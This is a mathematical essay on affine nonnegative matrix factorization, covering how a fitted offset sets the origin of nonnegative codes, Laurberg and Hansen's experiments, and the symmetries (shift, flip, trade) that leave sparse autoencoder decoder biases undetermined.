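# Affine nonnegative factorization and the learned origin of sparse autoencoder codes

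## What is an affine factorization, and why does nonnegativity need an origin?

Matrix factorization approximates a table of numbers by the product of two simpler tables. Write $n$ data points, each a vector of $d$ numbers, as the columns of a matrix $X$. The factorization is

$$X \approx DZ.$$

The columns $d_1,\dots,d_m$ of the dictionary $D$ are directions in the same space as the data. Each column of $Z$ is the code of one data point and lists how much of each direction goes into that point, so that $x \approx Dz = z_1d_1+\dots+z_md_m$. An affine factorization adds one more vector, the offset $b$, which is the same for every point:

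$$x \approx b + Dz.$$

An all-zero code reconstructs the offset $b$, so $b$ is the code's origin, and the coefficients describe every other point relative to it. People who study the internals of language models fit models of this kind to activations, the vectors that a network computes at one of its layers. They usually use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network whose learned parameters include such an offset.

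Without constraints, a factorization reveals very little about its data. The standard reason, given in *Convex Efficient Coding* (Dorrell, Latham and Whittington, 2026), is that replacing $D$ by $DB$ and $Z$ by $B^{-1}Z$, for any invertible $m \times m$ matrix $B$, leaves the product $DZ$ unchanged. Constraints on the factors remove some of this freedom, and the relevant one here is that codes must be nonnegative.

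### NMF, semi-NMF and the offset

Nonnegative matrix factorization (NMF) requires every entry of both $D$ and $Z$ to be zero or more. The columns of $D$ then can't cancel each other, which tends to make them look like parts of objects. *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2018) applies NMF to 13,232 photographs of faces with 49 dictionary columns, which come out as recognizable pieces of faces.

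NMF applies only to nonnegative data. Semi-NMF keeps the constraint on the codes but lets the dictionary and the data have entries of either sign. *A deep matrix factorization method for learning attribute representations* (2015) treats it as a soft form of clustering, where the columns of $D$ are cluster centers and the code describes how well a point matches each center. Activations have negative entries, and preprocessing them into nonnegative numbers may distort their geometry. That is why, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), most work that factorizes activations this way has used semi-NMF.

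Affine NMF and affine semi-NMF add a fitted offset to NMF and semi-NMF. Laurberg and Hansen introduced the offset into NMF in *On Affine Non-Negative Matrix Factorization* (2007) because a constant background in the data can make the ordinary factorization non-unique. In *Generalized Low Rank Models* (2014), Udell, Horn and colleagues fit the offset with the rest of the model, because subtracting the mean beforehand would put negative entries into the matrix, and NMF cannot represent those. Their offset is an extra dictionary column whose coefficient is 1 for every data point and whose entries carry no penalty. If the dictionary has no other columns, the fitted offset equals the mean of the data.

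### The cone and its tip

The cone of a set of vectors is the set of all their nonnegative combinations. Qi and van der Heijden (2025), in *A review of NMF, PLSA, LBA, EMA, and LCA*, use cones to interpret NMF geometrically. An exact factorization exists when the directions span a cone that contains all the data. That cone has its tip at zero. In the affine model, $x - b$ must lie in the cone of $D$, which moves the cone's tip to $b$ in the space of $x$.

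The four points in the plane below illustrate this. Their mean is $(3,3)$. The directions are $d_1=(2,1)$ and $d_2=(1,2)$, and the tip is at zero.

| Point | Code with tip at zero | Point minus the mean | Code for the same directions, tip at the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | (1, 0) | (−1, −2) | (0, −1) |
| (1, 2) | (0, 1) | (−2, −1) | (−1, 0) |
| (5, 4) | (2, 1) | (2, 1) | (1, 0) |
| (4, 5) | (1, 2) | (1, 2) | (0, 1) |

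Before centering, every code is nonnegative. Centering keeps the shape of the cloud, but two of the four points then have negative coefficients. Choosing two different directions cannot make all the coefficients nonnegative, because the centered points come in opposite pairs and no cone on two independent directions contains both a nonzero vector and its opposite.

The same thing happens in any number of dimensions. Suppose centered data had exact nonnegative codes on the linearly independent columns of $D$, with no offset. The centered points sum to zero, so $D$ times the sum of the codes is zero. Because the columns are independent, the sum of the codes is also zero. Nonnegative numbers sum to zero only if each of them is zero, so every code would be zero and every point would equal the mean.

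There are two ways to get nonnegative codes for the centered points. The first is to move the tip to $b=(-3,-3)$, which recovers the original codes. The second is to add a column to the dictionary. *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2014) proves that an exact semi-NMF never needs more than one column beyond the ordinary rank of the matrix. The extra column can be minus the sum of the others. Adding the same amount to every coefficient then leaves the point unchanged, so a large enough amount makes all the coefficients nonnegative. In the example, the extra column is $d_3=(-3,-3)$, the negative of the mean, and the point $(-1,-2)$ becomes $d_1+d_3$, with the code $(1,0,1)$.

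If we add a fourth column, so that the dictionary is $d_1, d_2, -d_1, -d_2$, and put the tip at the mean, each of the four points needs only one nonzero coefficient. That makes four in all, compared with six in the original description with two columns. An origin that looks wrong can therefore give a sparser code if the dictionary has more columns.

This matters for sparse autoencoders, which have many more dictionary columns than dimensions. The cone of so many directions can easily be the whole space, in which case nonnegativity constrains the position of the tip only when combined with sparsity. If each point can use only a few columns, it must lie in one of many thin cones that share the tip $b$. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) describes SAE reconstructions as a sparse nonnegative span, but its definition omits the offset, which leaves the tip at zero.

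### Principal component analysis has no tip

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the $k$-dimensional plane that comes closest to the data in squared distance. In the notation used here it fits $x \approx b + Uc$, where the $k$ columns of $U$ span the plane and the coefficients $c$ may have either sign. Now slide the offset within the plane by some vector $Ua$ and subtract $a$ from every code:

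$$(b + Ua) + U(c - a) = b + Uc.$$

The reconstruction is the same for every $a$. Udell and colleagues describe subtracting the mean before PCA as standard practice, and it matters because a plane without an offset has to pass through zero and may fit badly. But once the plane is in the right place, any point on it can serve as the offset, and the mean is just a convenient choice.

In a nonnegative model, the same shift replaces $z$ by $z-a$, which is not allowed if it has negative entries. Signed codes don't have this restriction. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that classical sparse coding uses signed codes, so one column can represent both a direction and its opposite. Classical sparse coding still depends on the origin, because a shift that leaves the reconstruction unchanged can turn zeros in the code into nonzeros.

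### Identifiability

Suppose some true dictionary and codes generated the data. The factorization is identifiable if fitting it recovers them up to the order and scale of the columns. These two ambiguities are harmless and unavoidable, because swapping two columns along with their coefficients, or doubling a column and halving its coefficients, does not change the product. Fu and colleagues stress that identifiability is a property of a model together with a fitting criterion. The same data can determine the factors under one criterion but not under another.

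Qi and van der Heijden show that NMF can have many exact solutions, using a small survey table that counts men and women in five classes of self-assessed health. Plotted as points in the plane, the five rows form a narrow fan, from 55% men in the "very good" row to 38% in the "very bad" row. Any two directions that enclose the fan give an exact NMF, as long as they don't go past the coordinate axes. Semi-NMF removes even that limit because it allows negative dictionary entries.

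For an affine model, we can also ask whether the data determine the offset $b$. Reordering and rescaling do not change $b$, so it is determined only if a single vector is possible. Dorrell and colleagues use a weaker standard. They study a network with offsets on both its input and output, and count it as a success when its latents match the true sources up to a constant shift. This is reasonable if the aim is to separate the sources from one another, but it leaves open where each source has its zero.

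### Three penalties on the code

Since many codes may fit equally well, most methods add a penalty to favor some over others. Three penalties are common. The L0 penalty counts the nonzero coefficients. The L1 penalty sums their absolute values, which for nonnegative codes is the sum of the coefficients. The squared penalty sums their squares.

Their effects are easiest to compare on a single column of length 1. If the data point lies at height $x>0$ along the column, and $z \ge 0$ is chosen to minimize $(x-z)^2$ plus $\lambda$ times the penalty, calculus gives the following.

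| Penalty | Value for the code (2, 1) | Best coefficient on one column |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | 2 | $x$ if $x^2>\lambda$, otherwise 0 |
| L1 | 3 | $x-\lambda/2$ if that is positive, otherwise 0 |
| Squared | 5 | $x/(1+\lambda)$, never exactly 0 |

L0 either sets a coefficient to zero or leaves it unchanged. L1 also sets some coefficients to exactly zero, but it makes the remaining ones too small, an effect known as shrinkage. The squared penalty shrinks every coefficient without setting any to zero. It is also lower when the same total is spread over several coefficients. For example, it is 9 for the code $(3,0)$ but only 5 for $(2,1)$, while the L1 penalty is 3 for both.

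L1 and squared penalties require a constraint on the size of the columns. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) explains that multiplying a column by a large $c$ and dividing its coefficient by $c$ lowers the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Fixing every column at length 1 prevents this. L0 doesn't need the constraint, since a rescaled nonzero coefficient is still nonzero. None of the three penalties applies to the offset $b$, so whatever $b$ accounts for adds nothing to the penalty.

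### The sparse autoencoder as an affine model

A sparse autoencoder learns to reconstruct activations from a mostly zero, nonnegative code. In its basic form, which *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) sets out for a general nonlinearity, it consists of two equations. With the common choice of ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers by zero, they are

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

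The first equation is the encoder, the second is the decoder, and each coordinate of $f(x)$ is a latent. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), start from the affine model, a centering term plus a nonnegative combination of directions, and identify the autoencoder's parts from it.

| Affine factorization | Sparse autoencoder |
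|---|---|
| Offset $b$ | Decoder bias $b_{\text{dec}}$ |
| Dictionary $D$ | Decoder matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$, column by column |
| Code $z$ | Latents $f(x)$ |
| No counterpart | Encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ and encoder bias $b_{\text{enc}}$ |

Their baseline minimizes squared reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty, with decoder columns of length 1. They use L0 only for evaluation, because gradient descent cannot minimize a count directly. Their dictionary for one layer of Gemma-7B, a Google language model, has about 131,000 columns.

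The main difference, shown in the last row of the table, is how the codes are computed. In a factorization, each code is a free variable, found by solving a small optimization problem for that data point. An SAE has to compute every code with the same matrix multiplication, added vector and ReLU. If the dictionary $D$ has exactly as many columns as the space has dimensions, and they are independent, then setting $W_{\text{enc}}=D^{-1}$ and $b_{\text{enc}}=-D^{-1}b$ gives every point in the cone its exact code. With more columns than dimensions, $D$ has no inverse, and in general no encoder of this form finds the best code for every point. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes the trade-off as fast inference, potentially at the expense of optimal sparsity. A theorem about factorizations therefore applies to an SAE only to the extent that its encoder can produce the codes in question.

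In both models the offset depends on everything else in the fit. For given codes and a given dictionary, the $b$ that minimizes squared error is

$$b = \bar{x} - D\bar{z},$$

the mean of the data minus what the dictionary contributes on average. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) uses this step to eliminate the decoder bias from the problem altogether, which leaves only mean-subtracted data and codes in the reconstruction error. In the four-point example the mean is $(3,3)$ and the average code is $(1,1)$, so $b=(3,3)-(3,3)=0$, where the tip was. With the four-column dictionary the average contribution of the columns is zero, and the formula returns $b=(3,3)$. Both fits are exact. Is a learned origin, then, a fact about the data, or a product of the dictionary size, the penalty and the encoder that someone chose for the fit?

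## How does affine NMF fit an offset, and what did its experiments show?

To test whether the offset fitted by affine NMF reflects the data, Laurberg and Hansen made data with a known offset and checked whether the fit recovered it. In each experiment, the data points share a constant part, such as the torso of a stick figure or a watermark on a photograph. A good fit should put this part only in the offset.

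In the notation used here, their model is

$$X \approx DZ + b\mathbf{1}^{\top},$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones with one entry per data point, so that $b\mathbf{1}^{\top}$ has a copy of $b$ in every column. (The paper writes $V \approx WH + W_0\mathbf{1}^{\top}$.) The dictionary, the codes and the offset must all be nonnegative.

### The cost and the three updates

The fit minimizes

$$\tfrac12\lVert X - DZ - b\mathbf{1}^{\top}\rVert_F^2 + \lambda\sum_{j,m} z_{jm},$$

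where $z_{jm}$ is the coefficient of column $d_j$ in data point $x_m$. The first term is half the sum of the squared errors over all entries of the matrix. The second is an L1 penalty on the codes, with a positive weight $\lambda$. The columns of $D$ have length 1, as an L1 penalty requires, while the offset can have any length.

No formula gives the minimum directly, so the algorithm starts from positive values and cycles through three updates. The updates are multiplicative, like those Lee and Seung used for ordinary NMF. Each multiplies an entry by a ratio above 1 if the entry should grow and below 1 if it should shrink. Below, $R = DZ + b\mathbf{1}^{\top}$ is the current reconstruction and $r_m$ is its column for data point $x_m$.

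The codes come first:

$$z_{jm} \leftarrow z_{jm}\,\frac{d_j^{\top}x_m}{d_j^{\top}r_m+\lambda}.$$

The ratio compares how far the data point and its reconstruction extend along $d_j$. Because $\lambda$ is in the denominator, a coefficient shrinks even when the two agree. A nonzero coefficient stops changing only when $d_j^{\top}(x_m-r_m)=\lambda$, so the reconstruction falls short of the data by $\lambda$ along every column in use, which is the shrinkage that L1 penalties cause.

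Next, the algorithm updates each dictionary column:

$$d_j \leftarrow d_j \otimes \frac{\sum_m z_{jm}\left(x_m + (r_m^{\top}d_j)\,d_j\right)}{\sum_m z_{jm}\left(r_m + (x_m^{\top}d_j)\,d_j\right)}.$$

Here $\otimes$ and the fraction work entry by entry, and the algorithm then rescales the column to length 1. Without the second term in each bracket, this would be the ordinary NMF update, which increases an entry of $d_j$ if the data exceed the reconstruction there, averaged over the points that use the column. The second terms remove the part of the change that would only lengthen the column. Laurberg and Hansen took the updates for the codes and the dictionary from Eggert and Körner's work on sparse NMF, and changed only the definition of $R$.

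The offset has the simplest update:

$$b \leftarrow b \otimes \frac{X\mathbf{1}}{R\mathbf{1}}.$$

Multiplying by $\mathbf{1}$ on the right sums each row over the data points, so the update multiplies each entry of $b$ by the row's average in the data divided by its average in the reconstruction. The published formula instead has $\mathbf{1}^{\top}$ on the left, which would sum over the wrong index and give a vector of the wrong shape. *Extracting Gene Expression Profiles Common to Colon and Pancreatic Adenocarcinoma* (Badea, 2008) correctly sums over samples.

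A positive entry of $b$ stops changing when the two averages agree, which is the condition $b=\bar{x}-D\bar{z}$ from the previous section. If the dictionary's average contribution to a row is larger than the data's average in that row, that entry of $b$ goes to zero, since it can't be negative.

### A faster algorithm for the same model

Hou, Xing and Xu (2014), in *HALS-based algorithm for affine non-negative matrix factorization*, argue that these updates converge too slowly and don't guarantee that the factors stay nonnegative. To illustrate the slow convergence, suppose the data in some row average 6, the dictionary contributes 3 on average, and $b_i$ is currently 1. With the other factors fixed, the best value of $b_i$ is 3, but the multiplicative update gives $1\times 6/4=1.5$, then 2, then 2.4, and approaches 3 only gradually.

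Hierarchical alternating least squares (HALS), which Hou and colleagues use instead, takes one dictionary column or one row of codes at a time. It solves for the best values while holding everything else fixed, and replaces any negative results by zero. For the offset, this works out to

$$b \leftarrow \max(0,\ \bar{x}-D\bar{z}),$$

which reaches 3 in one step. Hou and colleagues consider HALS well suited to affine NMF because the offset fits into the same scheme as the other factors, and they report that simulated data confirm its efficiency.

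Their second complaint applies when noise makes some of the data negative, because $d_j^{\top}x_m$ can then be negative and a coefficient can change sign. It is harder to see how it applies to nonnegative data, since the updates then only multiply nonnegative numbers by ratios of nonnegative numbers.

*Algorithms for Non-Negative Matrix Factorization on Noisy Data With Negative Values* (2023) presents another way to handle negative data, called Shift-NMF. The method adds the same constant to every entry of the data and of the reconstruction, just large enough to make the data nonnegative. The constant cancels in the error, so the factorization still approximates the original data and its cone still has its tip at zero. The shift is a numerical aid and doesn't replace a fitted offset.

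### Why not subtract each row's minimum?

An easier way to estimate an offset is to take the smallest value in each row of $X$ and subtract it before running NMF. Without noise, this estimate is correct if, for every row, some data point uses none of the columns that contribute to that row. If a row has no such point, its minimum is too high.

Noise causes a different problem. Laurberg and Hansen note that Gaussian noise can make the data negative, in which case the minimum doesn't reveal the true offset. More data makes this worse. If a row has a true offset of 2, no contribution from the dictionary, and Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1, the smallest of 100 values is about −0.5 on average, and the smallest of 10,000 is about −1.9. But the average of 10,000 values is usually within 0.02 of the true offset. A fitted offset depends on averages like this one, and also on whether the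 fit has found the right dictionary and codes.

### Why a spare column doesn't solve the problem

Because the offset $b$ is a nonnegative vector, ordinary NMF can represent it with one extra column that equals $b$ and has the coefficient 1 in every data point. However, other solutions fit equally well, so ordinary NMF won't necessarily find this one.

Take any other column $d_j$ and a small positive number $\varepsilon$. Add $\varepsilon b$ to $d_j$, and lower the spare column's coefficient in each data point from 1 to $1-\varepsilon z_{jm}$. The two columns together then contribute

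$$(1-\varepsilon z_{jm})\,b + z_{jm}(d_j+\varepsilon b) = b + z_{jm}d_j,$$

exactly as before. All the numbers stay nonnegative as long as $\varepsilon$ is at most 1 divided by the largest coefficient of $d_j$.

For example, let $b=(1,1)$ and $d_1=(1,0)$, and take two data points with coefficients 0 and 2, which are $(1,1)$ and $(3,1)$. With $\varepsilon=\tfrac12$, the column $d_1$ becomes $(1.5,\,0.5)$ and the spare column's coefficients become 1 and 0. The fit is still exact, since the second point is twice the new column. But the new column includes half of the offset, and the spare column appears to be absent from the second point.

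The affine model fixes the coefficient of $b$ at 1, which rules out any change that requires that coefficient to be $1-\varepsilon z_{jm}$. Some other changes remain possible.

Laurberg (2008), in *Non-negative Matrix Factorization*, calls it well known that a positive offset makes NMF non-unique. Donoho and Stodden had given a geometric reason in *When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?* If every entry of the data is strictly positive, many cones fit around the points, as they did around the fan of survey rows in the previous section. An offset without zeros makes every entry of noiseless data strictly positive. *Theorems on Positive Data*, by Laurberg, Christensen and colleagues (2008), shows more generally that a factorization with a constant row of codes cannot be unique, and the exchange above is a case of this theorem.

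Some methods still use a free column for the baseline. *A New Family of Poisson Non-negative Matrix Factorization Methods* (2026) first fits a model with a single factor, then adds the other factors with small positive starting values to encourage a baseline factor that is present in every sample. This gives the optimizer a good starting point, but it doesn't stop the exchange, because the fit in these models depends only on the product of the two factor matrices.

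### Fixing the coefficient in a general solver

Udell and colleagues' generalized low rank models include PCA, NMF, k-means clustering and many other methods. Each method is defined by an error measure and penalties on the codes and the dictionary. These penalties can also express constraints. For example, nonnegativity is a penalty that equals zero for nonnegative numbers and infinity for all others.

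To fit the extra column that holds the offset, Udell and colleagues change only the penalties and leave the solver as it is. If $r$ is the original penalty on a code $z$, the new penalty on the longer code $(z_0,z)$ is

$$r'(z_0,z)=\begin{cases} r(z) & \text{if } z_0=1,\\ \infty & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The new dictionary penalty does not apply to the extra column. The solver then alternates as usual, improving the codes with the dictionary fixed and the dictionary with the codes fixed. The fitted extra column is the offset. The same method can also give each data point its own constant.

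Because nonnegativity is itself a penalty, removing all penalties from the extra column also allows Udell and colleagues' offset to be negative, unlike Laurberg and Hansen's. The original codes of the four centered points in the previous section require the offset $(-3,-3)$, which Udell and colleagues' version can find and Laurberg and Hansen's cannot.

Standardizing data means subtracting each feature's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Udell and colleagues write that this "makes no sense" for NMF because it produces negative entries, but only the subtraction does that, since dividing by a positive number doesn't change signs. To scale the features, they suggest dividing each feature's error by its variance in the cost function. This leaves the data unchanged, including its zeros, which subtracting a mean would usually make nonzero.

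The fitted offset also depends on the error measure. If the dictionary has no other columns, the offset equals the mean under squared error and the median under absolute error.

### Tests on simulated data

Laurberg and Hansen compared their method with ordinary NMF and with sparse NMF, which has the same L1 penalty but no offset. They gave the other two methods one more column than the affine method so that all three could produce reconstructions of the same rank.

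The first test used 2,000 simulated points in the plane, generated from two directions and an offset. Ordinary and sparse NMF each found two vectors very close to the true offset and a third that mixed the offset with one of the true directions, as expected from the exchange argument. Their failure would not have shown up in the reconstruction error, because the wrong vectors could also reproduce the data. Affine NMF found vectors close to the true ones.

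The second test measured recovery in 100 dimensions, with ten columns and an offset, all drawn uniformly at random. Laurberg and Hansen drew the codes from an exponential distribution and rescaled each one to sum to 1. They varied the number of data points up to 200 and compared five methods. Two were new to this test, ordinary and sparse NMF run after subtracting each row's minimum from the data, and the other three were those already mentioned.

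To score the results, they split the data into 11 layers, one for each column multiplied by its coefficients and one for the offset. The score was the total squared error across the layers, divided by their total squared size:

$$\frac{\sum_{j=0}^{10}\lVert V^{(j)}-R^{(j)}\rVert_F^2}{\sum_{j=0}^{10}\lVert V^{(j)}\rVert_F^2},$$

where $V^{(j)}$ is a true layer and $R^{(j)}$ is the fitted one. This is a sensible score, because the harmless rescaling of columns doesn't affect it. A method also can't do well by getting the sum right and the parts wrong.

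Ordinary and sparse NMF did not recover the true factors. Subtracting the minimum helped, and the affine method did best. The paper notes that the methods with an explicit offset had an advantage because they build in the fact that the offset's coefficient is always 1. That caveat is fair, but this is also the assumption being tested. The result shows that the assumption helps when it is true, but the experiment did not test data where the shared component varies in strength.

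The description of this test mentions no noise, so the test doesn't check the argument that noise makes a row's minimum a poor estimate of its offset. Since the codes sum to 1, the dictionary's contribution to a row is a weighted average of ten positive numbers. That average is always positive, so even without noise the row's minimum is always larger than the true offset.

### Tests on images

Donoho and Stodden had built a collection called Swimmer to study when NMF finds the right parts. It has 256 black-and-white pictures of a stick figure, each 32 by 32 pixels. The figure has four limbs, each with four possible positions, and the collection contains every combination. Every picture has the same 12-pixel torso, and each limb has 6 pixels. The correct description consists of 17 pictures that don't overlap, 16 for the limbs and one for the torso.

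When Donoho and Stodden ran ordinary NMF on Swimmer, it separated the limb positions but left "ghosts" of the torso in several of them. In Laurberg and Hansen's experiment, both ordinary and sparse NMF put the torso into every part. Only the affine method found the 17 separate pictures.

The sparsity penalty didn't help sparse NMF here, and a calculation shows why it can't. Suppose that pixels have the value 1 where the figure is drawn, and compare two exact descriptions of a Swimmer image. One keeps the torso separate. The other adds a quarter of the torso to every limb picture, so the four limbs in each image together supply a whole torso and the separate one is no longer needed. With columns of length 1, the L1 penalty for an image is the sum of the lengths of the pictures it uses.

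| Description | Penalty in sparse NMF | Penalty in sparse affine NMF |
|---|---|---|
| Torso separate | $\sqrt{12}+4\sqrt{6}\approx 13.3$ | $4\sqrt{6}\approx 9.8$ |
| Quarter of the torso in every limb picture | $4\sqrt{6.75}\approx 10.4$ | $4\sqrt{6.75}\approx 10.4$ |

Sparse NMF penalizes a separate torso component in every image, so including the torso in the limb components gives a lower penalty. The affine model can put the torso in the offset, which isn't penalized, so keeping the torso separate from the limbs then gives the lower penalty.

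The last experiment used 197 portraits from the business cards of faculty in Aalborg University's Department of Electronic Systems. The photographer had centered and scaled the faces by hand. The images were 30 by 40 pixels, with white as zero, and each had a university watermark. Laurberg and Hansen fitted 25 pictures to these portraits with each method. The pictures from ordinary NMF were very noisy. With sparse NMF, the watermark was visible in about half, and many didn't correspond to a single part of the portrait. With the affine method, the watermark appeared only in the offset, and most of the other pictures showed one part.

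They also plotted the data and the fitted pictures in two dimensions, with the watermark along one axis and hair along the other. Ordinary and sparse NMF had no picture that captured the watermark without also capturing hair. The affine method's pictures lay close to one axis or the other.

The portraits are the closest of the four tests to real data, but only the watermark has a known correct answer. Whether a picture shows "one part" of a face is a judgment by eye. The offset may also contain more than the watermark. Laurberg and Hansen point out that if the coefficients never fall below some nonnegative levels $h$, one can subtract those levels and write

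$$D(Z+h\mathbf{1}^{\top}) = DZ+(Dh)\mathbf{1}^{\top}.$$

A facial feature that appears to some degree in every portrait can therefore contribute to the offset, as the watermark does.

### Evidence from gene expression

Badea tested an offset without any sparsity penalty. The data were measurements of gene activity, and the offset was meant to absorb each gene's constant level. In a small synthetic dataset, 50 of the genes were constant. Ordinary NMF built these genes out of combinations of the clusters it had found. With an offset, the constant genes had no part in any cluster, and the method recovered the original groups of samples much more accurately. A penalty on the codes therefore can't explain the improvement in this example.

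Badea then factorized 76 pancreatic and 204 colon samples together, using a shared dictionary but a separate offset for each tissue. One cluster that distinguished pancreatic tumors from healthy tissue was also active in 91 of the 182 colon tumors. This use of the model is reasonable because two tissues can have different baselines and still share a disease process. But Badea doesn't report the same analysis without offsets, so we can't tell how much the offsets contributed. The R package NMF now includes the method, and R Documentation's *NMFOffset-class* describes the offset as a baseline for each feature that is constant across samples.

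### How strong is the claim of improved uniqueness?

Laurberg and Hansen claim in their abstract that the affine model has "improved uniqueness properties". Their evidence is the four experiments, and the paper has no theorem stating when the offset is unique. It also does not report the values of $\lambda$, although the Swimmer calculation suggests that the penalty contributed to the results.

A failed fit doesn't by itself prove that a model is ambiguous, because alternating algorithms may stop at a solution that isn't the best one, as Udell and colleagues warn. But the exchange argument shows that ordinary NMF with a spare column is ambiguous. The mixed dictionaries fit exactly as well as the true one, so a better optimizer would not rule them out.

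The experiments leave more doubt about the affine model, because on both datasets something other than the quality of the fit must have determined the offset. Every Swimmer image has exactly one position for each limb, so even with the offset's coefficient fixed at 1, part of the torso can move from the offset into the limb pictures without changing the fit. In the recovery test, the codes sum to 1, so subtracting a vector from the offset and adding it to all ten columns also leaves the fit unchanged.

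## Which changes of offset leave the fit unchanged?

Moving part of the Swimmer torso from the offset into the limb pictures doesn't change how well an affine factorization fits. Three other kinds of change also leave the fit unchanged, and each follows from rearranging $x=b+Dz$. The resulting descriptions differ in where the origin is and which coefficients are zero, but reconstruction error gives no basis for choosing between them.

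*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) lists three ways a sparse autoencoder's features are ambiguous: their order, their scale, and the option of writing one feature as a positive combination of others. All three leave the tip of the cone in place. The changes below, which I'll call shift, flip, trade and change of basis, can move it.

The example throughout is the four points $(3,1)$, $(5,1)$, $(3,3)$ and $(4,2)$. The first three are the corners of a right triangle, and $(4,2)$ is the midpoint of its longest side. Here are two exact descriptions of the four points.

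| Point | Code from (3, 1), directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) | Code from (5, 1), directions (−1, 0) and (−1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | (0, 0) | (2, 0) |
| (5, 1) | (2, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (3, 3) | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |
| (4, 2) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |

With the origin at $(3,1)$, the point $(4,2)$ is an equal mixture of two directions. With the origin at $(5,1)$, it uses only one.

### Shift

For any vector $c$ with one entry per latent,

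$$b+Dz=(b-Dc)+D(z+c).$$

With the dictionary fixed, adding $c$ to every code and subtracting $Dc$ from the offset leaves the fit unchanged. The new codes must be nonnegative, so $c_j$ can't be lower than minus the smallest value $z_j$ takes in the data. If each latent is zero for at least one data point, $c$ can't have negative entries. If the dictionary's columns are also linearly independent, the offset, which is the tip of the cone, can only move to positions where the new cone contains the old one.

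With the offset at $(3,1)$ and the directions $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, the shift $c=(1,1)$ moves the offset to $(2,0)$. The codes, in the order of the table, become $(1,1)$, $(3,1)$, $(1,3)$ and $(2,2)$. The shift $c=(3,1)$ moves the offset to zero, and the codes are then the points themselves. After either shift, none of the codes has a zero coefficient.

Moving constant levels from the codes into the offset, as Laurberg and Hansen do, is a shift. The reverse isn't always possible. If each code is zero for some input, a shift can't lower the codes without making them negative, so it can bring an offset $b$ to zero only if $b=Dc$ for some nonnegative $c$, meaning that $b$ lies in the cone of the dictionary. The offset $(3,1)$ is in the cone of $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, so a shift can remove it. With the dictionary vectors $(-1,0)$ and $(-1,1)$, no shift can remove the offset $(5,1)$, because writing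 it in terms of them takes the coefficients $-6$ and $1$, and the first is negative.

When the columns are independent, we can remove the shift by requiring every latent to be zero for at least one data point. Both descriptions in the table satisfy this convention, so it gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

### Flip

Suppose that $z_j$ never exceeds some number $M$. Then

$$b+z_jd_j=(b+Md_j)+(M-z_j)(-d_j),$$

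and the other latents contribute as before. The flipped latent is zero where the old one was at $M$, and at $M$ where the old one was zero. If $z_j$ recorded how much of something was present, the new coefficient records how much is missing, and the origin now includes the full amount.

In the description from $(3,1)$, both latents reach a maximum of 2. Flipping one or both of them gives three more exact descriptions.

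| Point | (1, 0) reversed, offset (5, 1) | (0, 1) reversed, offset (3, 3) | Both reversed, offset (5, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | (2, 2) |
| (5, 1) | (0, 0) | (2, 2) | (0, 2) |
| (3, 3) | (2, 2) | (0, 0) | (2, 0) |
| (4, 2) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

With both directions reversed, the origin $(5,3)$ lies outside the triangle and no data point has the all-zero code, although each latent is still zero at some data point. In general, $m$ latents that each vary between zero and a maximum allow $2^m$ combinations of flips.

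If codes can be signed, reversing a column is harmless, since replacing $d_j$ and $z_j$ by $-d_j$ and $-z_j$ preserves the offset and every zero. If codes must be nonnegative, reversing a column requires a flip, which moves the origin and changes which points have a zero. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls an SAE identifiable if independent trainings on infinite data are guaranteed to give approximately the same dictionary and codes, up to order and sign. The paper also notes that most SAE activation functions allow only positive coefficients, so for those SAEs the sign ambiguity is not harmless.

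Dorrell and colleagues use the freedom to choose each source's sign in their identifiability proof. They measure each source from its mean and negate it if its lowest value is farther from the mean than its highest value is. This gives every source a standard orientation for the proof, but it doesn't establish which end of the source means "absent".

The same algebra appears in the restricted Boltzmann machine, an older type of network that assigns a probability to every joint state of its binary visible and hidden units. Melchior, Fischer and Wiskott (2013) explain in *How to Center Binary Deep Boltzmann Machines* that replacing a hidden unit $h$ by $1-h$ leaves these probabilities unchanged if the parameters change to match. Writing out the terms shows that the unit's weights and bias change sign and its old weights are added to the visible bias, as in a flip with $M=1$. Their model also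 allows a shift, in which measuring the hidden units from $\lambda'$ instead of $\lambda$ changes the visible bias from $b$ to $b+W(\lambda'-\lambda)$.

Equivalent descriptions may not be equally easy to learn. Ordinary training gives a better model of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, than of the same images with black and white exchanged, even though any model of one can be converted into an equally good model of the other. The results differ because the gradient depends on how the model is written. So if a training run settles on one origin, that isn't evidence that other origins fit worse.

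### Trade

Suppose that some weighted sum of the coefficients is the same for every data point, so that $a^{\top}z=s$ for a fixed vector $a$ and number $s$. Then, for any vector $u$ in the space of the data,

$$(b-su)+(D+ua^{\top})z=b+Dz-su+u(a^{\top}z)=b+Dz.$$

The change adds $a_ju$ to each column $d_j$ and subtracts $su$ from the offset, while the codes stay the same. If each code has exactly one active latent from a group, always with coefficient 1, then $a$ has a 1 for each member of the group and zeros elsewhere, and $s=1$. Regression has a similar problem when it includes an intercept and an indicator for every category. The usual remedy is to drop one category's indicator, which makes that category's effect part of the intercept.

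If the sum $a^{\top}z$ is only roughly constant, the trade adds an error of $u(a^{\top}z-s)$ to each reconstruction, where $s$ is the average of the sum. The mean squared length of this error is $\lVert u\rVert^2$ times the variance of $a^{\top}z$. A nearly constant sum can therefore leave the offset poorly determined, even if not exactly ambiguous.

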